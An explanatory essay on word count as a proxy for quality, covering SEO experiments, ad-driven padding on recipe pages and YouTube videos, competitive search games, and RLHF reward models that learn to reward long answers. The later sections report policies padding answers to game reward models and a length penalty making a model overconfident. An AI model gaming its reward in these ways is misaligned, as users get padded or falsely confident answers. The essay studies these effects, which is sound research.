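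SE Ranking's *Internal docs leak reveals Google myths and internal features* describes one attribute that does involve length, a score from 0 to 512 for the originality of short content. If Google uses this score in ranking, length affects the score's role only to the extent that it determines which pages receive one. But a short page could still do well by being original, and the score doesn't reward a long page for adding another thousand words.

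There is stronger evidence that Google uses clicks to rank pages. Google had repeatedly denied this, but Fishkin's source disputed the denials. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, had already testified in the US government's antitrust case in October 2023 that a ranking system called Navboost uses 13 months of users' click records. His testimony is a reason to read the company's denials carefully, but it doesn't show that Google also counts words.

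A search engine that uses click data could reward length indirectly if it treated long visits as a sign of satisfaction. Backlinko's larger study found that sites ranked higher when visitors stayed longer, by about one place for every three seconds. These were averages for whole sites, and Backlinko notes that good content might both keep visitors longer and rank well. A long story above a recipe could also lengthen visits because readers have to scroll past it. It is unknown whether such padding has ever raised a page's position through Google's click data.

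### Changing the text and measuring the result

Companies that sell SEO testing software have come closest to an experiment. SearchPilot divides similar pages on a client's site into two groups, changes one group and uses the other to help forecast the traffic the changed pages would have received without the change. In one test, a travel company removed text from low down on its main sales pages, where few visitors were likely to read it. Visits from search fell by 3.8 per cent, or about 9,800 a month.

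An online shop that made a similar change got a different result. Haugen (2024), in *How does removing SEO text impact SEO performance?*, reports that removing text from the bottom of the shop's category pages raised search traffic from mobile phones but had a negligible effect on desktop traffic. Mobile traffic also rose when the shop repeated the test on another part of the site. Haugen suspects the text had made the pages tedious to scroll on a phone.

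Leemans (2023), in *SEO Split Test Result*, describes a third test, in which another shop removed 100 to 200 words from the top of its category pages. After 30 days he found no statistically significant change in traffic and concluded that the text had no value for SEO. But the test may have been too small to detect a modest effect, such as the travel company's 3.8 per cent.

None of these tests isolates length, because the deleted text also contained words that people search for and affected how easily visitors could use the page. Tests that add material have the same problem. In another SearchPilot test, pages of nutritional information gained nearly 20 per cent more search traffic after the site added specification tables and links to related products, which made the pages more useful as well as longer.

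411 Locals, which builds websites for small businesses, deliberately varied the word count. It divided 80 sites into four groups of 20 and gave them home pages and blog posts of either 300 or 500 words. The company chose the group with 300 words for both as the winner, mainly because its rankings improved fastest. After two months, however, 76.2 per cent of that group's queries had reached the first page, practically the same as the 77.8 per cent for sites with short home pages and long blog posts. The company had hoped to spend less time writing, so in this case the commercial interest favoured short pages.

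Projects that lengthened existing pages haven't answered the question either. MDN (2017), Mozilla's reference site for web developers, expanded 20 "thin" pages on the advice of an SEO contractor. Fourteen didn't appear in anyone's Google results during at least one of the two periods measured. One of the others went from 15 clicks a month to 111, but the whole site was growing and the project had no control group. MDN decided the numbers didn't justify a larger project.

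The strongest reported gain comes from RepublishAI's *Controlled Study of 15,000 URLs Finds Small Content Updates Ineffective* (2026), a press release from a company that sells software for updating web pages. Pages that grew by 31 to 100 per cent rose by an average of 5.45 places over 76 days, while pages that were not updated fell by 2.51 (p = 0.026). The study did not assign pages to be updated at random, although RepublishAI calls it controlled. Site owners may have expanded the pages they thought most promising, and also improved them in other ways.

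Pages with changes of 11 to 30 per cent lost 2.18 places. The company was surprised by this and presented it as a possible harm, although the unchanged pages lost slightly more. If Google consistently rewarded extra words, the moderately changed pages should have done clearly better than the unchanged ones.

Top-ranked pages were longer on average for product-review searches in 2022 and 2023, but the largest of the industry studies found no such trend within Google's first page for searches in general. Adding text plausibly helps when it lets a page match more queries or leads other sites to link to it. There is little evidence that Google rewards the number of words itself, though outsiders can't rule it out.

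A better test would randomly assign many similar pages to three groups. The first would stay unchanged, the second would gain 1,000 words of padding with no new information or search terms, and the third would gain 1,000 words useful to readers. If only the third group rose in the rankings, that would be evidence that search engines don't reward length itself. If the second group also rose, publishers would have a reason to pad their pages.

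## How publishers and Google responded to each other

A publisher may have good reasons to lengthen a page even if Google gives no credit for the number of words. The best-known examples are recipe pages, many of which begin with a personal story and several paragraphs of tips, so readers must scroll a long way to reach the recipe. Bloggers may want to match more searches, copy a successful rival or make room for advertisements, although people often blame Google for the length. A change to Google's ranking function would affect each of these motives differently.

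### Why a blogger might lengthen a recipe page

Some bloggers write long pages because they think Google counts the words. In *What 1,000 food blog audits has taught me about SEO*, a 2022 guest article for Search Engine Land, a consultant who had worked only with food sites since 2015 says that myths about search are rampant among food bloggers, including one about word count. Some bloggers take advice from coaches whose own sites are smaller than theirs. A blogger who lengthens a page and then sees it rise will probably credit the extra words even if something else caused the rise, so a false belief about length can persist.

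Software can encourage this kind of thinking, because many marketing tools grade websites. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes Google's John Mueller on owners who try to raise their grade from 52 to 59 in the hope that Google will favour their sites. Mueller says Google doesn't reduce a website to a single number like this. The grade is a proxy for Google's ranking, which is itself a proxy for how well a page serves readers.

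Google acknowledges that extra text can also help a page match more searches. Danny Sullivan, for years Google's public liaison for search, gives the example of a plumber who hears that "plumbing" is a popular search term and publishes a history of plumbing, which attracts readers who will never hire him. A recipe site funded by advertising, however, earns money from almost any visitor.

A blogger who only wants to match more searches needn't lengthen the recipe page, though. In Search Engine Journal's *Google On Recipe Pages*, Mueller tells a food blogger that she could put the recipe on one page and the supporting questions on another. He says Google should be able to tell that the recipe matters more if the recipe page is the only one that links to the second, and can still show the second page to people who search for something on it. He warns that too many pages about one dish could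 dilute the value Google gives each.

Imitation is another motive. The consultant sees food bloggers blindly copy the plugins, themes and habits of bigger sites. This is risky because a large site may rank well thanks to links from other sites, which can offset mistakes that would badly hurt a smaller site's ranking. A newcomer who copies the long introduction doesn't also get the links that the large site has built up over ten years. If the links explain the rank, the newcomer has made the mistake that the opening section called causal Goodhart.

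Advertising gives publishers a reason to write longer pages even if length doesn't affect search ranking. Suppose a site shows one advertisement for every 300 words and earns $2 each time a thousand advertisements appear. If readers scroll to the end, a 600-word recipe page shows two advertisements and earns $4 per thousand visits. Adding an 1,800-word introduction raises this to eight advertisements and $16. The longer version would earn more even if it lost almost three-quarters of its visitors. Padding would therefore be profitable even if a search engine ignored length or penalised it slightly. The consultant makes the same point and adds that advertising companies are reluctant to discourage padding.

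Some long introductions are worth reading. The cooking-science articles at Serious Eats, an American food site, explain how the writers tested a dish and why one method worked better than another. A reader whose omelettes keep sticking to the pan may learn more from that explanation than from the recipe, and can apply it to other dishes. Other readers enjoy knowing what a dish means to the person who cooks it. Somebody who only needs the number of eggs will find all of this a nuisance.

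### Ten-minute videos

On a recipe page, it is hard to tell the advertising motive from the others because one introduction can serve all of them. An old YouTube rule makes them easier to separate. Videos shorter than ten minutes could have only one advertising break, while videos of ten minutes or longer could have any number. Few people knew this until November 2015, when a new YouTube editing tool made the option obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the change to study how advertising affects what people make.

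Anna Kerkhof, an economist in Munich, collected data on German YouTube channels from January 2013 to January 2017. She kept those whose median video before the new tool appeared was shorter than ten minutes, which left 15,877 channels and about 1.35 million videos. The main analysis covers the 10,599 channels that carried advertising.

Before November 2015, the distribution of video lengths was smooth around the ten-minute mark. Afterwards, videos bunched just above ten minutes, mainly on channels that had already been making videos almost that long. The share of videos lasting between ten and fourteen minutes rose on channels with advertising but not on channels without it. In a random sample of 500 advertising channels, the average number of advertising breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose from 0.86 to 1.04.

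Media companies had another reason to make longer videos. One told Digiday, a trade publication, that it wanted people to watch for longer because it believed YouTube favoured this. But watching time doesn't jump at ten minutes, and channels without advertisements would want it too. The bunching is therefore good evidence that the advertising rule itself changed video lengths.

To measure the effect on content, Kerkhof counted a channel as having responded if its share of ten-to-fourteen-minute videos rose by at least five percentage points. 2,513 channels met this test. Comparing them directly with the rest would be misleading, because channel owners who care more about money may both lengthen their videos and choose popular subjects. She therefore used the length of each channel's earlier videos. A channel whose videos usually ran nine minutes had much less to add to reach ten than one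 whose videos ran three, and neither owner had chosen that length with the rule in mind.

Each extra minute in the length of a channel's earlier videos made the channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to respond. It also made the channel's later videos 0.6 points less likely to cover mainstream subjects, meaning those with keywords in the top 1 per cent by views for that month and category. If earlier length affected the choice of subject only by making it easier to pass ten minutes, then responding made a video about 20 percentage points less likely to cover a mainstream subject (0.6 / 0.029). This is a large drop, since about 45 per cent of videos had covered such subjects before.

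Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers put up with advertisements in exchange for content. If a hundred channels cover the same subject, a viewer who dislikes the advertisements can go elsewhere, but a channel with a subject of its own can show more of them without losing its audience. Advertising and imitation can thus both lengthen what people publish while pushing their choice of subject in opposite directions. A personal story above a recipe could serve a similar purpose, since no rival has the same story, but this is a guess.

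The share of viewers' ratings that were positive fell by about four percentage points, from 91 per cent, though viewers may have been objecting to the ad breaks and not to the videos. Views rose, but Kerkhof points out that YouTube takes a share of the advertising income, so it may have recommended videos with more breaks. She did not measure whether the added minutes contained anything worthwhile.

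"You can tell when a video is stretched to be eligible," one publisher said in Digiday's *YouTube’s lowered mid-roll ad requirement may lead to shorter videos from publishers*. The article adds that stretching can backfire, because YouTube's timeline shows where each break will come. Viewers who see one near the end may expect filler after it and stop watching before the advertisement plays. Social Media Today reports YouTube's announcement that it would lower the threshold to eight minutes, and the change took effect in July 2020. Publishers no longer had to stretch an eight-minute video by two minutes, but they now had the same incentive to stretch a seven-minute video that they had previously had with a nine-minute one.

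### Competing under a hidden ranking function

Imitation is hard to study on the web because pages, links and ranking functions all change at once. Researchers at the Technion in Haifa and Yahoo Research therefore organised competitions among students on an information retrieval course. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes the first competition. Each student tried to get a document to the top of the ranking for a given query. After every round, the students saw the ranking and could revise their documents for the next round. They did not know the ranking function or the features it used, and they had an incentive to write good documents that would also rank well.

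The students gradually made their documents more like the ones that had ranked highest in earlier rounds. They did this so regularly that Raifer and colleagues could predict with high accuracy which losing document would rank first in the next round. The researchers needed only a few measures of how a document had changed, mainly relative to the previous winner, and did not need to know the ranking function.

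Raifer and colleagues show that copying the winner can be rational. In their mathematical game, every document has a position on a line from 0 to 1, which could stand for a single feature such as length. A publisher gets 1 point for coming first in a round, minus a tiny penalty that grows with how far she moves her document. She knows only that the ranking function has a single peak, so scores rise up to some best position and fall beyond it.

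Suppose that the feature is length and that a 300-word page loses to a 900-word page. The best length must be more than 300 words, because otherwise the score would fall from 300 to 900 words and the shorter page would have won. It could be 400, 900 or 2,000 words. Adding words might therefore put the losing page first, but cutting words could only lower its score. If a 2,000-word page also lost to the 900-word page, its author should cut words, by the same reasoning.

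Raifer and colleagues define a publisher's regret as the gap between what she earned and what she could have earned had she known the ranking function. A publisher who wants to minimise her worst possible regret should move to the nearest document that might still be the peak. If everyone does this, no publisher can reduce her worst regret by acting differently, and every loser moves closer to the last winner. Since moving takes effort, nobody moves further than necessary, which fits the gradual changes the students made.

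Imitation spreads whatever features the winner has, so it makes pages longer only if winners tend to be longer than losers. The most effective ranking functions, including the one used in the competition, also have more than one peak, although the students behaved as if it had only one. The competition ranked documents only by their content, so a student who copied the winner's text copied everything that had made it win, whereas copying the text of a web page that ranks well because of its links would leave those links behind.

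#### Several queries at once

Real pages usually compete for more than one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) reports four competitions in which 84 students wrote documents for 30 topics, each with three queries. Each competition lasted ten rounds, and documents could have at most 150 words. Two competitions used a ranking function that combined nine features, including document length, and the other two used a neural network. Within each pair, students could use AI writing tools in one competition but not in the other. Their bonus marks depended on a document's median rank across the three queries. Students were not told that each game also included at least two programs that used the language model GPT-3.5 to write documents.

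Losing documents again became more like the winners. They also grew longer and more varied in vocabulary over the four rounds before their first win, especially under the ranking function that used length as a feature. In 2017, when students competed for one query, their vocabulary had become less varied. Nachimovsky and Raiber suggest that a writer with one query narrows the text to fit it, while a writer with three adds material to cover them all. That would be a very small-scale example of the query-matching motive, although the 150-word limit left little room for padding.

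Covering several queries worked much better under one ranking function than the other. About two-thirds of winning documents came first for all three queries when ranked with the combined features, compared with fewer than 9 per cent with the neural network.

Competing for several queries can also prevent the market from stabilising. In a simplified model, a publisher divides a page's emphasis among the queries, and the page's score for a query rises until half the page is about it, then falls. Nachimovsky and Raiber give a case with two publishers and three queries. The queries might be "omelette recipe", "omelette fillings" and "how to flip an omelette". The publishers take turns, and each makes the best possible response to the other's page.

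| Move | Page A (recipe / fillings / flipping) | Page B (recipe / fillings / flipping) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% / 40% / 0% | 20% / 30% / 50% | |
| B rewrites | 30% / 40% / 0% | 40% / 50% / 10% | B wins all three queries |
| A rewrites | 50% / 30% / 20% | 40% / 50% / 10% | A wins recipe and flipping |
| B rewrites | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0% / 40% / 30% | B wins fillings and flipping |

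The last row is the same as the first except that A and B have swapped places, as have the recipe and flipping queries, so the publishers can repeat the cycle indefinitely. There is a stable outcome, in which both pages give half their emphasis to the recipe and half to fillings, but publishers taking turns in this way may never reach it. If the best share for a query were more than half a page, no outcome would be stable, and readers would see the top pages change constantly for reasons unrelated to cooking.

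#### Language models as authors

Letting students use AI tools made their documents less alike. Those documents resembled the previous round's texts, including the winners, less than documents written unaided did. Students using the tools still looked at winners. Of the 44 prompts they shared with the researchers, 24 included at least one winning document from the previous round.

Language models seem to produce less varied documents when they compete without people. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) had small language models play all the authors in 30-round competitions for 30 queries. They gave each author a different character, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, and showed it earlier rankings. The models' documents were more alike than those of students in a comparable contest, but outright copying was only slightly more common. After seven rounds, there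 were on average 3.8 different documents among four students, compared with 3.75 and 3.6 among four models. In a five-author competition with Google's Gemma model, only about half the documents were distinct by the end.

The two findings may be compatible, because the students wrote their own prompts, while all the authors in one of the automated competitions were the same model with the same settings, each given a different character. Some of the similarity probably comes from the shared model and settings and would have appeared without any competition. The choice of language model also affected the outcome more than the choice of ranking function did.

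People who judged the top documents rated the models' texts higher than the students' for quality but slightly lower for relevance. Telling the models not to copy made their documents more distinct, but quality and relevance were lower in most rounds. Imitation may therefore spread good features as well as useless ones. The lengths of successive rounds' winners converged among students but not among models, whose texts the researchers cut off at 256 tokens.

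A search engine could discourage copying by rewarding results that differ from each other, so that a page repeating the top result would score lower than an equally relevant page with something new. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) studied such ranking functions in *Search results diversification in competitive search*, and later work credits them with showing that rewarding variety weakens the herd effect. But Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that two common ways of rewarding variety may leave publishers with no stable outcome, so that they keep rewriting their pages. The researchers also propose ranking functions that guarantee a stable outcome. Their proof assumes that publishers know the ranking function, which Google's publishers don't.

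### Google's updates and advice

Google began trying to make low-value pages less profitable long before these competitions. In February 2011 it released an update, later known as Panda, that lowered the ranking of sites with shallow or copied text. Its best-known targets were content farms, companies that produced huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people were searching for. Google said the update noticeably affected about 12 per cent of queries in the United States. Amit Singhal, one of the two employees who announced the update, had led the work on pivoted length normalisation fifteen years earlier.

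Google may have unintentionally encouraged longer pages with its Panda update. It followed the update with a list of questions for site owners, including whether their articles were short or lacked substance. Although a careful reader would conclude that an article needs substance, length is much easier to check, and a publisher whose short pages had just lost their traffic might well have decided to write more.

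In August 2022, Google announced the helpful content system, which was meant to lower the ranking of text written mainly to attract search traffic. The announcement included the word-count denial quoted earlier. Padding became riskier because the system scored whole sites, so a large amount of unhelpful material could lower the ranking of a site's good pages too. Google made the system part of its main ranking process in March 2024.

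In October 2023 Google addressed recipes specifically, when Sullivan answered a user of the social network X who had asked whether it would really rank a bare list of ingredients and instructions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Recipe Bloggers* (2023) reports his answer that some people want only the ingredients, some want a recipe from a person or place they know, and others like to read about its background. He thought Google should respect a writer who tells a story because she believes it matters to her readers. But he also knew of the complaints about long recipe pages, and advised publishers who wanted to reach impatient readers to make the key parts easy to find.

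Later that day Sullivan criticised a page that explained what the dish was in its first paragraph and said similar things in the third and fifth. Its tips, notes and answers to common questions also repeated one another. He told the publisher to keep the repetition if it helped readers, and to drop it if they had added it because they believed Google wanted long content. This is sensible advice for a writer, who knows her own reasons, but it would be hard to turn into a ranking rule. The text is the same in both cases, so a search engine can't determine from it why somebody wrote it.

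The guidelines that Google revised in January 2025 avoid this difficulty by describing what the reader has to go through. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Guidelines Warns Of Significant Scrolling On Recipe Blogs* (2025) quotes their example of a page that deserves a "Low" rating. The page gives a recipe for Butterbeer, a drink from the Harry Potter books, with the ingredients near the top and the instructions near the bottom, after photographs and reviews of other foods at the Universal Studios theme park. Advertisements interrupt the page throughout, and the link that jumps to the recipe is hard to find. A publisher has some reason to keep the link hard to find, because readers who use it skip the advertisements in between.

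The guidelines also say that the page could earn a higher rating if it were better organised, with less filler and fewer distractions. They set no maximum length, so a long article on cooking science would avoid most of these criticisms if its recipe were easy to find, and a much shorter page could still fail by burying its recipe.

The guidelines are for quality raters, people whom Google pays to assess search results. Google uses their ratings to compare versions of its ranking system, for example by checking whether a proposed change puts better-rated pages at the top. A Low rating for the Butterbeer page would therefore not move it down unless Google adopted a version that ranks pages of that kind lower. The ratings are a proxy too, but publishers can't raise them directly, since they don't choose the raters or the pages that raters see. They can, however, read the published guidelines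 and improve whatever the examples mention. In this case, that would make the recipe easier to find on the page, which is what readers were asking for.

Sometimes Google has withdrawn the reward. Publishers could add code that made a list of questions and answers appear with their link in the search results. Many put it on every page because it gave them more space on the screen, and Mueller said Google had begun to show fewer of these lists as a result. Google could do this easily because it controls its own results page, but it doesn't control what advertisers pay for. It is unclear whether recipe pages have become shorter since 2023. The year-long study of product reviews found that most updates had only a short-lived effect on spam.

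### Short pieces for language models

AI search has created the opposite incentive. Services such as Google's AI Overviews find relevant passages on the web and have a language model write an answer from them. Marketers began advising publishers to split their pages into small, self-contained pieces, a practice known as chunking, because they believed language models handle such pieces better.

Researchers have found that most dense retrievers favour short text, which gives the idea some technical basis. A publisher who puts each answer in a separate piece might benefit from that bias, though less so if the search system already divides pages into passages before comparing them with the query, as many do. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) cites evidence that ranking systems built on language models also favour text written by language models, which would give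 publishers a reason to let a model rewrite their pages.

On a Google podcast released in January 2026, Sullivan asked publishers not to chunk their text for language models. He had checked with Google's engineers, and they agreed. He also didn't want publishers to produce separate versions of a page for language models and people. He conceded that chunking might help in some cases, perhaps in more than a few. But he expected Google's systems to keep moving towards favouring text written for people, so the effort might be wasted after the next change.

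*Search Engine Land* accepted much of this argument in *Google doesn’t want you to create bite-sized chunks of your content*, and admitted that it had published many columns in favour of chunking. The site, which belongs to the marketing software company Semrush, still told readers to test what works and follow the data.

Sullivan offered a forecast without measurements, and Google has an interest in discouraging people from writing for its ranking systems. The earlier finding that page length had almost no correlation with citation in AI Overviews doesn't show whether writing in short pieces helps, because a long page can consist of many small pieces. A fair test would be to publish the same information on matched pages, some in continuous prose and others in short pieces, and count how often AI search cites each. The test would also need to run through several updates, because Sullivan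 claims that any advantage won't last. A publisher who depends on this month's advertising income might take a temporary advantage anyway.

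## Longer answers from models trained on human preferences

The language models behind AI search are trained partly on human ratings, using the method described in the opening section, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training can lengthen their answers even though no advertiser pays for the extra words. If people comparing pairs of answers often prefer the fuller one, the reward model may learn to score answers higher for length itself.

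### How length gets into the score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

This is the formula from the opening section in another form. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters. The data don't record why a rater preferred one answer.

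Suppose each useful point in an answer is worth 1 to the reader and length is worth nothing. In every training pair, one answer has two more useful points than the other and is 100 words longer. People then choose the longer answer 88 per cent of the time, because 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88. If the reward model's score is a × (useful points) + b × (hundreds of words), the model fits these choices perfectly whenever 2a + b = 2, which many values of a and b satisfy.

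| a (score per useful point) | b (score per 100 words) | Gain from 300 words of padding | Gain from two more useful points at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

All three rows fit the data equally well, but only a = 1 and b = 0 gives usefulness its full weight. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer a padded answer to the unpadded one 95 per cent of the time. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct this; the developer needs pairs in which the more useful answer is the same length or shorter. Real data contain some such pairs, but a network can detect length much more easily than usefulness, so it may still rely on length.

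Leo Gao and colleagues have suggested that answer length may be a case of causal Goodhart. A policy that adds words to raise its score resembles the editor who demanded 2,000 words from every contributor.

### The experiments of 2023

Researchers had already noticed that answers grew during RLHF, but most of them dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made it the subject of a study. (This is Prasann Singhal, not the Amit Singhal who worked on pivoted length normalisation.)

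They used three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with upvotes deciding which answer counts as preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model that was instructed to be helpful or unhelpful, so no person compared them. The preferred answer was longer in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a modest imbalance.

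For each set, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta. Training also penalised the policy for drifting from the starting model. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible answers.

To find how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and his co-authors sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Length hardly varies within a bucket, so it explains little of the gain there. The rest of the gain came from the policy's shift to longer answers. The researchers also trained policies on a reward that depended only on length, 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer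 of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

By this accounting, length explains 98 per cent of the gain on WebGPT, 47 per cent on Stack and 73 per cent on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because training lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty the two sets overlapped more, and length's share was about 85 per cent. The Stack model already wrote close to the maximum length, so it had less room to gain by writing longer answers. The method also doesn't show whether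 the longer answers deserved their higher scores, since they may have contained more information.

The win rates come from language models that simulate human judges. Such judges can favour long answers too, but these did not simply reward length. The longest of eight answers generated by the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive text would have taken the policy far from the starting model, so it had to reach its target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. A crude proxy with a moderate target and a limit on how far the policy could move therefore did almost as well as a learned one. This reflects poorly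 on the learned reward models, but it also suggests that length was a passable guide to quality over that range.

Changing the policy's training often reduced the growth in length but never eliminated it, and always lowered the reward. The best result came from rescaling the reward on WebGPT, which shortened answers from 230 to 128 tokens. The judges found these answers practically as good as the standard policy's, with a win rate of 49 per cent. On the other two datasets, rescaling clearly lowered the win rate.

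The researchers traced the bias mainly to the reward models. During training, these models scored the two answers in most pairs almost equally. In the pairs where they made confident predictions, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and their confident errors usually favoured the longer answer. The models may therefore have learned mostly from a small number of easy examples.

### Reward models in 2026

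*A Long Way to Go* describes small models from 2023. Developers have since curated training data to remove the preference for wordy answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 477 words. If length has no improper influence, a reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier version.

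All five models showed a statistically significant length bias, but its direction varied. An older model performed no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several of the newer models penalised wordiness and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A reader might reasonably want a 477-word solution shortened, but would hardly accept a wrong answer to get a shorter one. The experiment covers only mathematics, so it can't establish how these models treat advice or explanations, where more of the extra text may be useful.

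The general claim that reward models favour long answers is therefore out of date. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also found in preliminary experiments that policies learn to exploit length only with some models and datasets. A developer has to measure the bias before correcting it, since a penalty designed for the older models could make a newer one worse.

### Penalising length

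The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

new reward = old reward − α × tokens.

If α equals the reward that the reward model wrongly adds per token, padding no longer raises the score. In the example above with a = 0.5 and b = 1, that means subtracting 1 point per 100 words. A larger α makes the policy drop useful text as well. The right value can change during training, because the relation between reward and length changes as the policy writes different answers.

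When Singhal and his co-authors tried a similar penalty, the policy failed to learn at all on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's only 44 per cent of the time. *ODIN* (2024) reports more success with a carefully tuned constant, which improved GPT-4's ratings of answers at a given length.

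A length penalty can shorten answers but also make a model less accurate and its confidence less reliable. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But accuracy on trivia questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems.

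Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. With the penalty, the policy could no longer gain reward through length and gained more by sounding certain. The researchers used one of the newer reward models from the mathematics experiment, so the penalty may also have been correcting a length bias that the developers had already removed or reversed.

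Penalising length could also encourage flattery. The same researchers collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreeing politely takes longer. However, the length penalty had no significant effect on flattery in the researchers' training experiment.

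### Balancing the data or splitting the score

Other repairs change the reward model. To balance the training data, a developer groups pairs by the difference in length and discards some until the longer answer wins as often as it loses in each group. In the invented example, the longer answer wins 88 pairs in every 100, so the developer would keep only 12 of those and the 12 it loses. The reward model would then learn that two useful points and 100 words together add nothing to the score, or 2a + b = 0. It could meet this condition by giving no weight to either, or by scoring useful points correctly and subtracting 2 from the score for every 100 words. Balancing removes the credit for length along with evidence that people wanted the information.

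The effect of balancing varied widely across the three datasets. For Stack, it reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and still beat the standard policy 57 per cent of the time. For WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted human choices 52.6 per cent of the time, little better than chance. For RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so length must still have been useful to the model in some way that balancing did not remove.

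*ODIN* keeps all the data and splits the reward model's score into a quality score and a length score.

1. The sum of the two scores has to predict which answer people preferred, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
2. A second training term pushes the length score to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality score not to.
3. A third term keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features of the network.
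4. When the policy's training begins, the developer throws the length score away and uses only the quality score.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) had used a similar idea, with one part of the reward model learning the length bias so that the main part wouldn't. After *ODIN* was trained on 22,065 comparisons, its quality score had a correlation of only −0.03 with length on separate test data. Its accuracy on that data was 69.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Eight students compared answers from policies matched for average answer length, some trained with *ODIN* and others with a length penalty, and preferred the *ODIN* answers.

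On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality score's accuracy rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent, which is still below chance. One possible reason is that the training removes the correlation between score and length across a batch of different questions, so the score can still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

Bu and colleagues tested both repairs on WebGPT and found that they overcorrected. They divided the pairs into "length-sensitive" ones, where length seemed to matter to the choice, and "length-neutral" ones. Their own method, ALBM, adds a third component to *ODIN*'s two. It uses only the question to set the weight of the length score.

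| Repair | Accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

Balancing and *ODIN* more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs. Part of this increase was inevitable, because Bu and her co-authors sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. A reward model that always rates the longer answer higher will be right on pairs where the longer one was chosen, whatever the answers say. But overall accuracy also fell, so the uncorrected model had been getting some useful information from length.

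The difference carried over to the trained policies. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with balanced data won 25 per cent of its comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 45 per cent. *ODIN*'s policy won about as often as it lost, while ALBM's won 37 per cent and lost 28 per cent, despite writing shorter answers than the uncorrected policy. This fits the intuition that "explain to me like I'm five" calls for a longer answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. But ALBM still learns from raters, so if they overrate long answers to a certain kind of question, it will learn to overrate them too.

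Another method, which takes less compute, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores afterwards. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts from each answer the reward that is typical for its length. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested this on five reward models. The average size of the correlation between reward and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four newer models now scored shorter ones higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Comparisons between answers to the same question are the ones that matter in training, because the policy is trained to give the best answer to each question.

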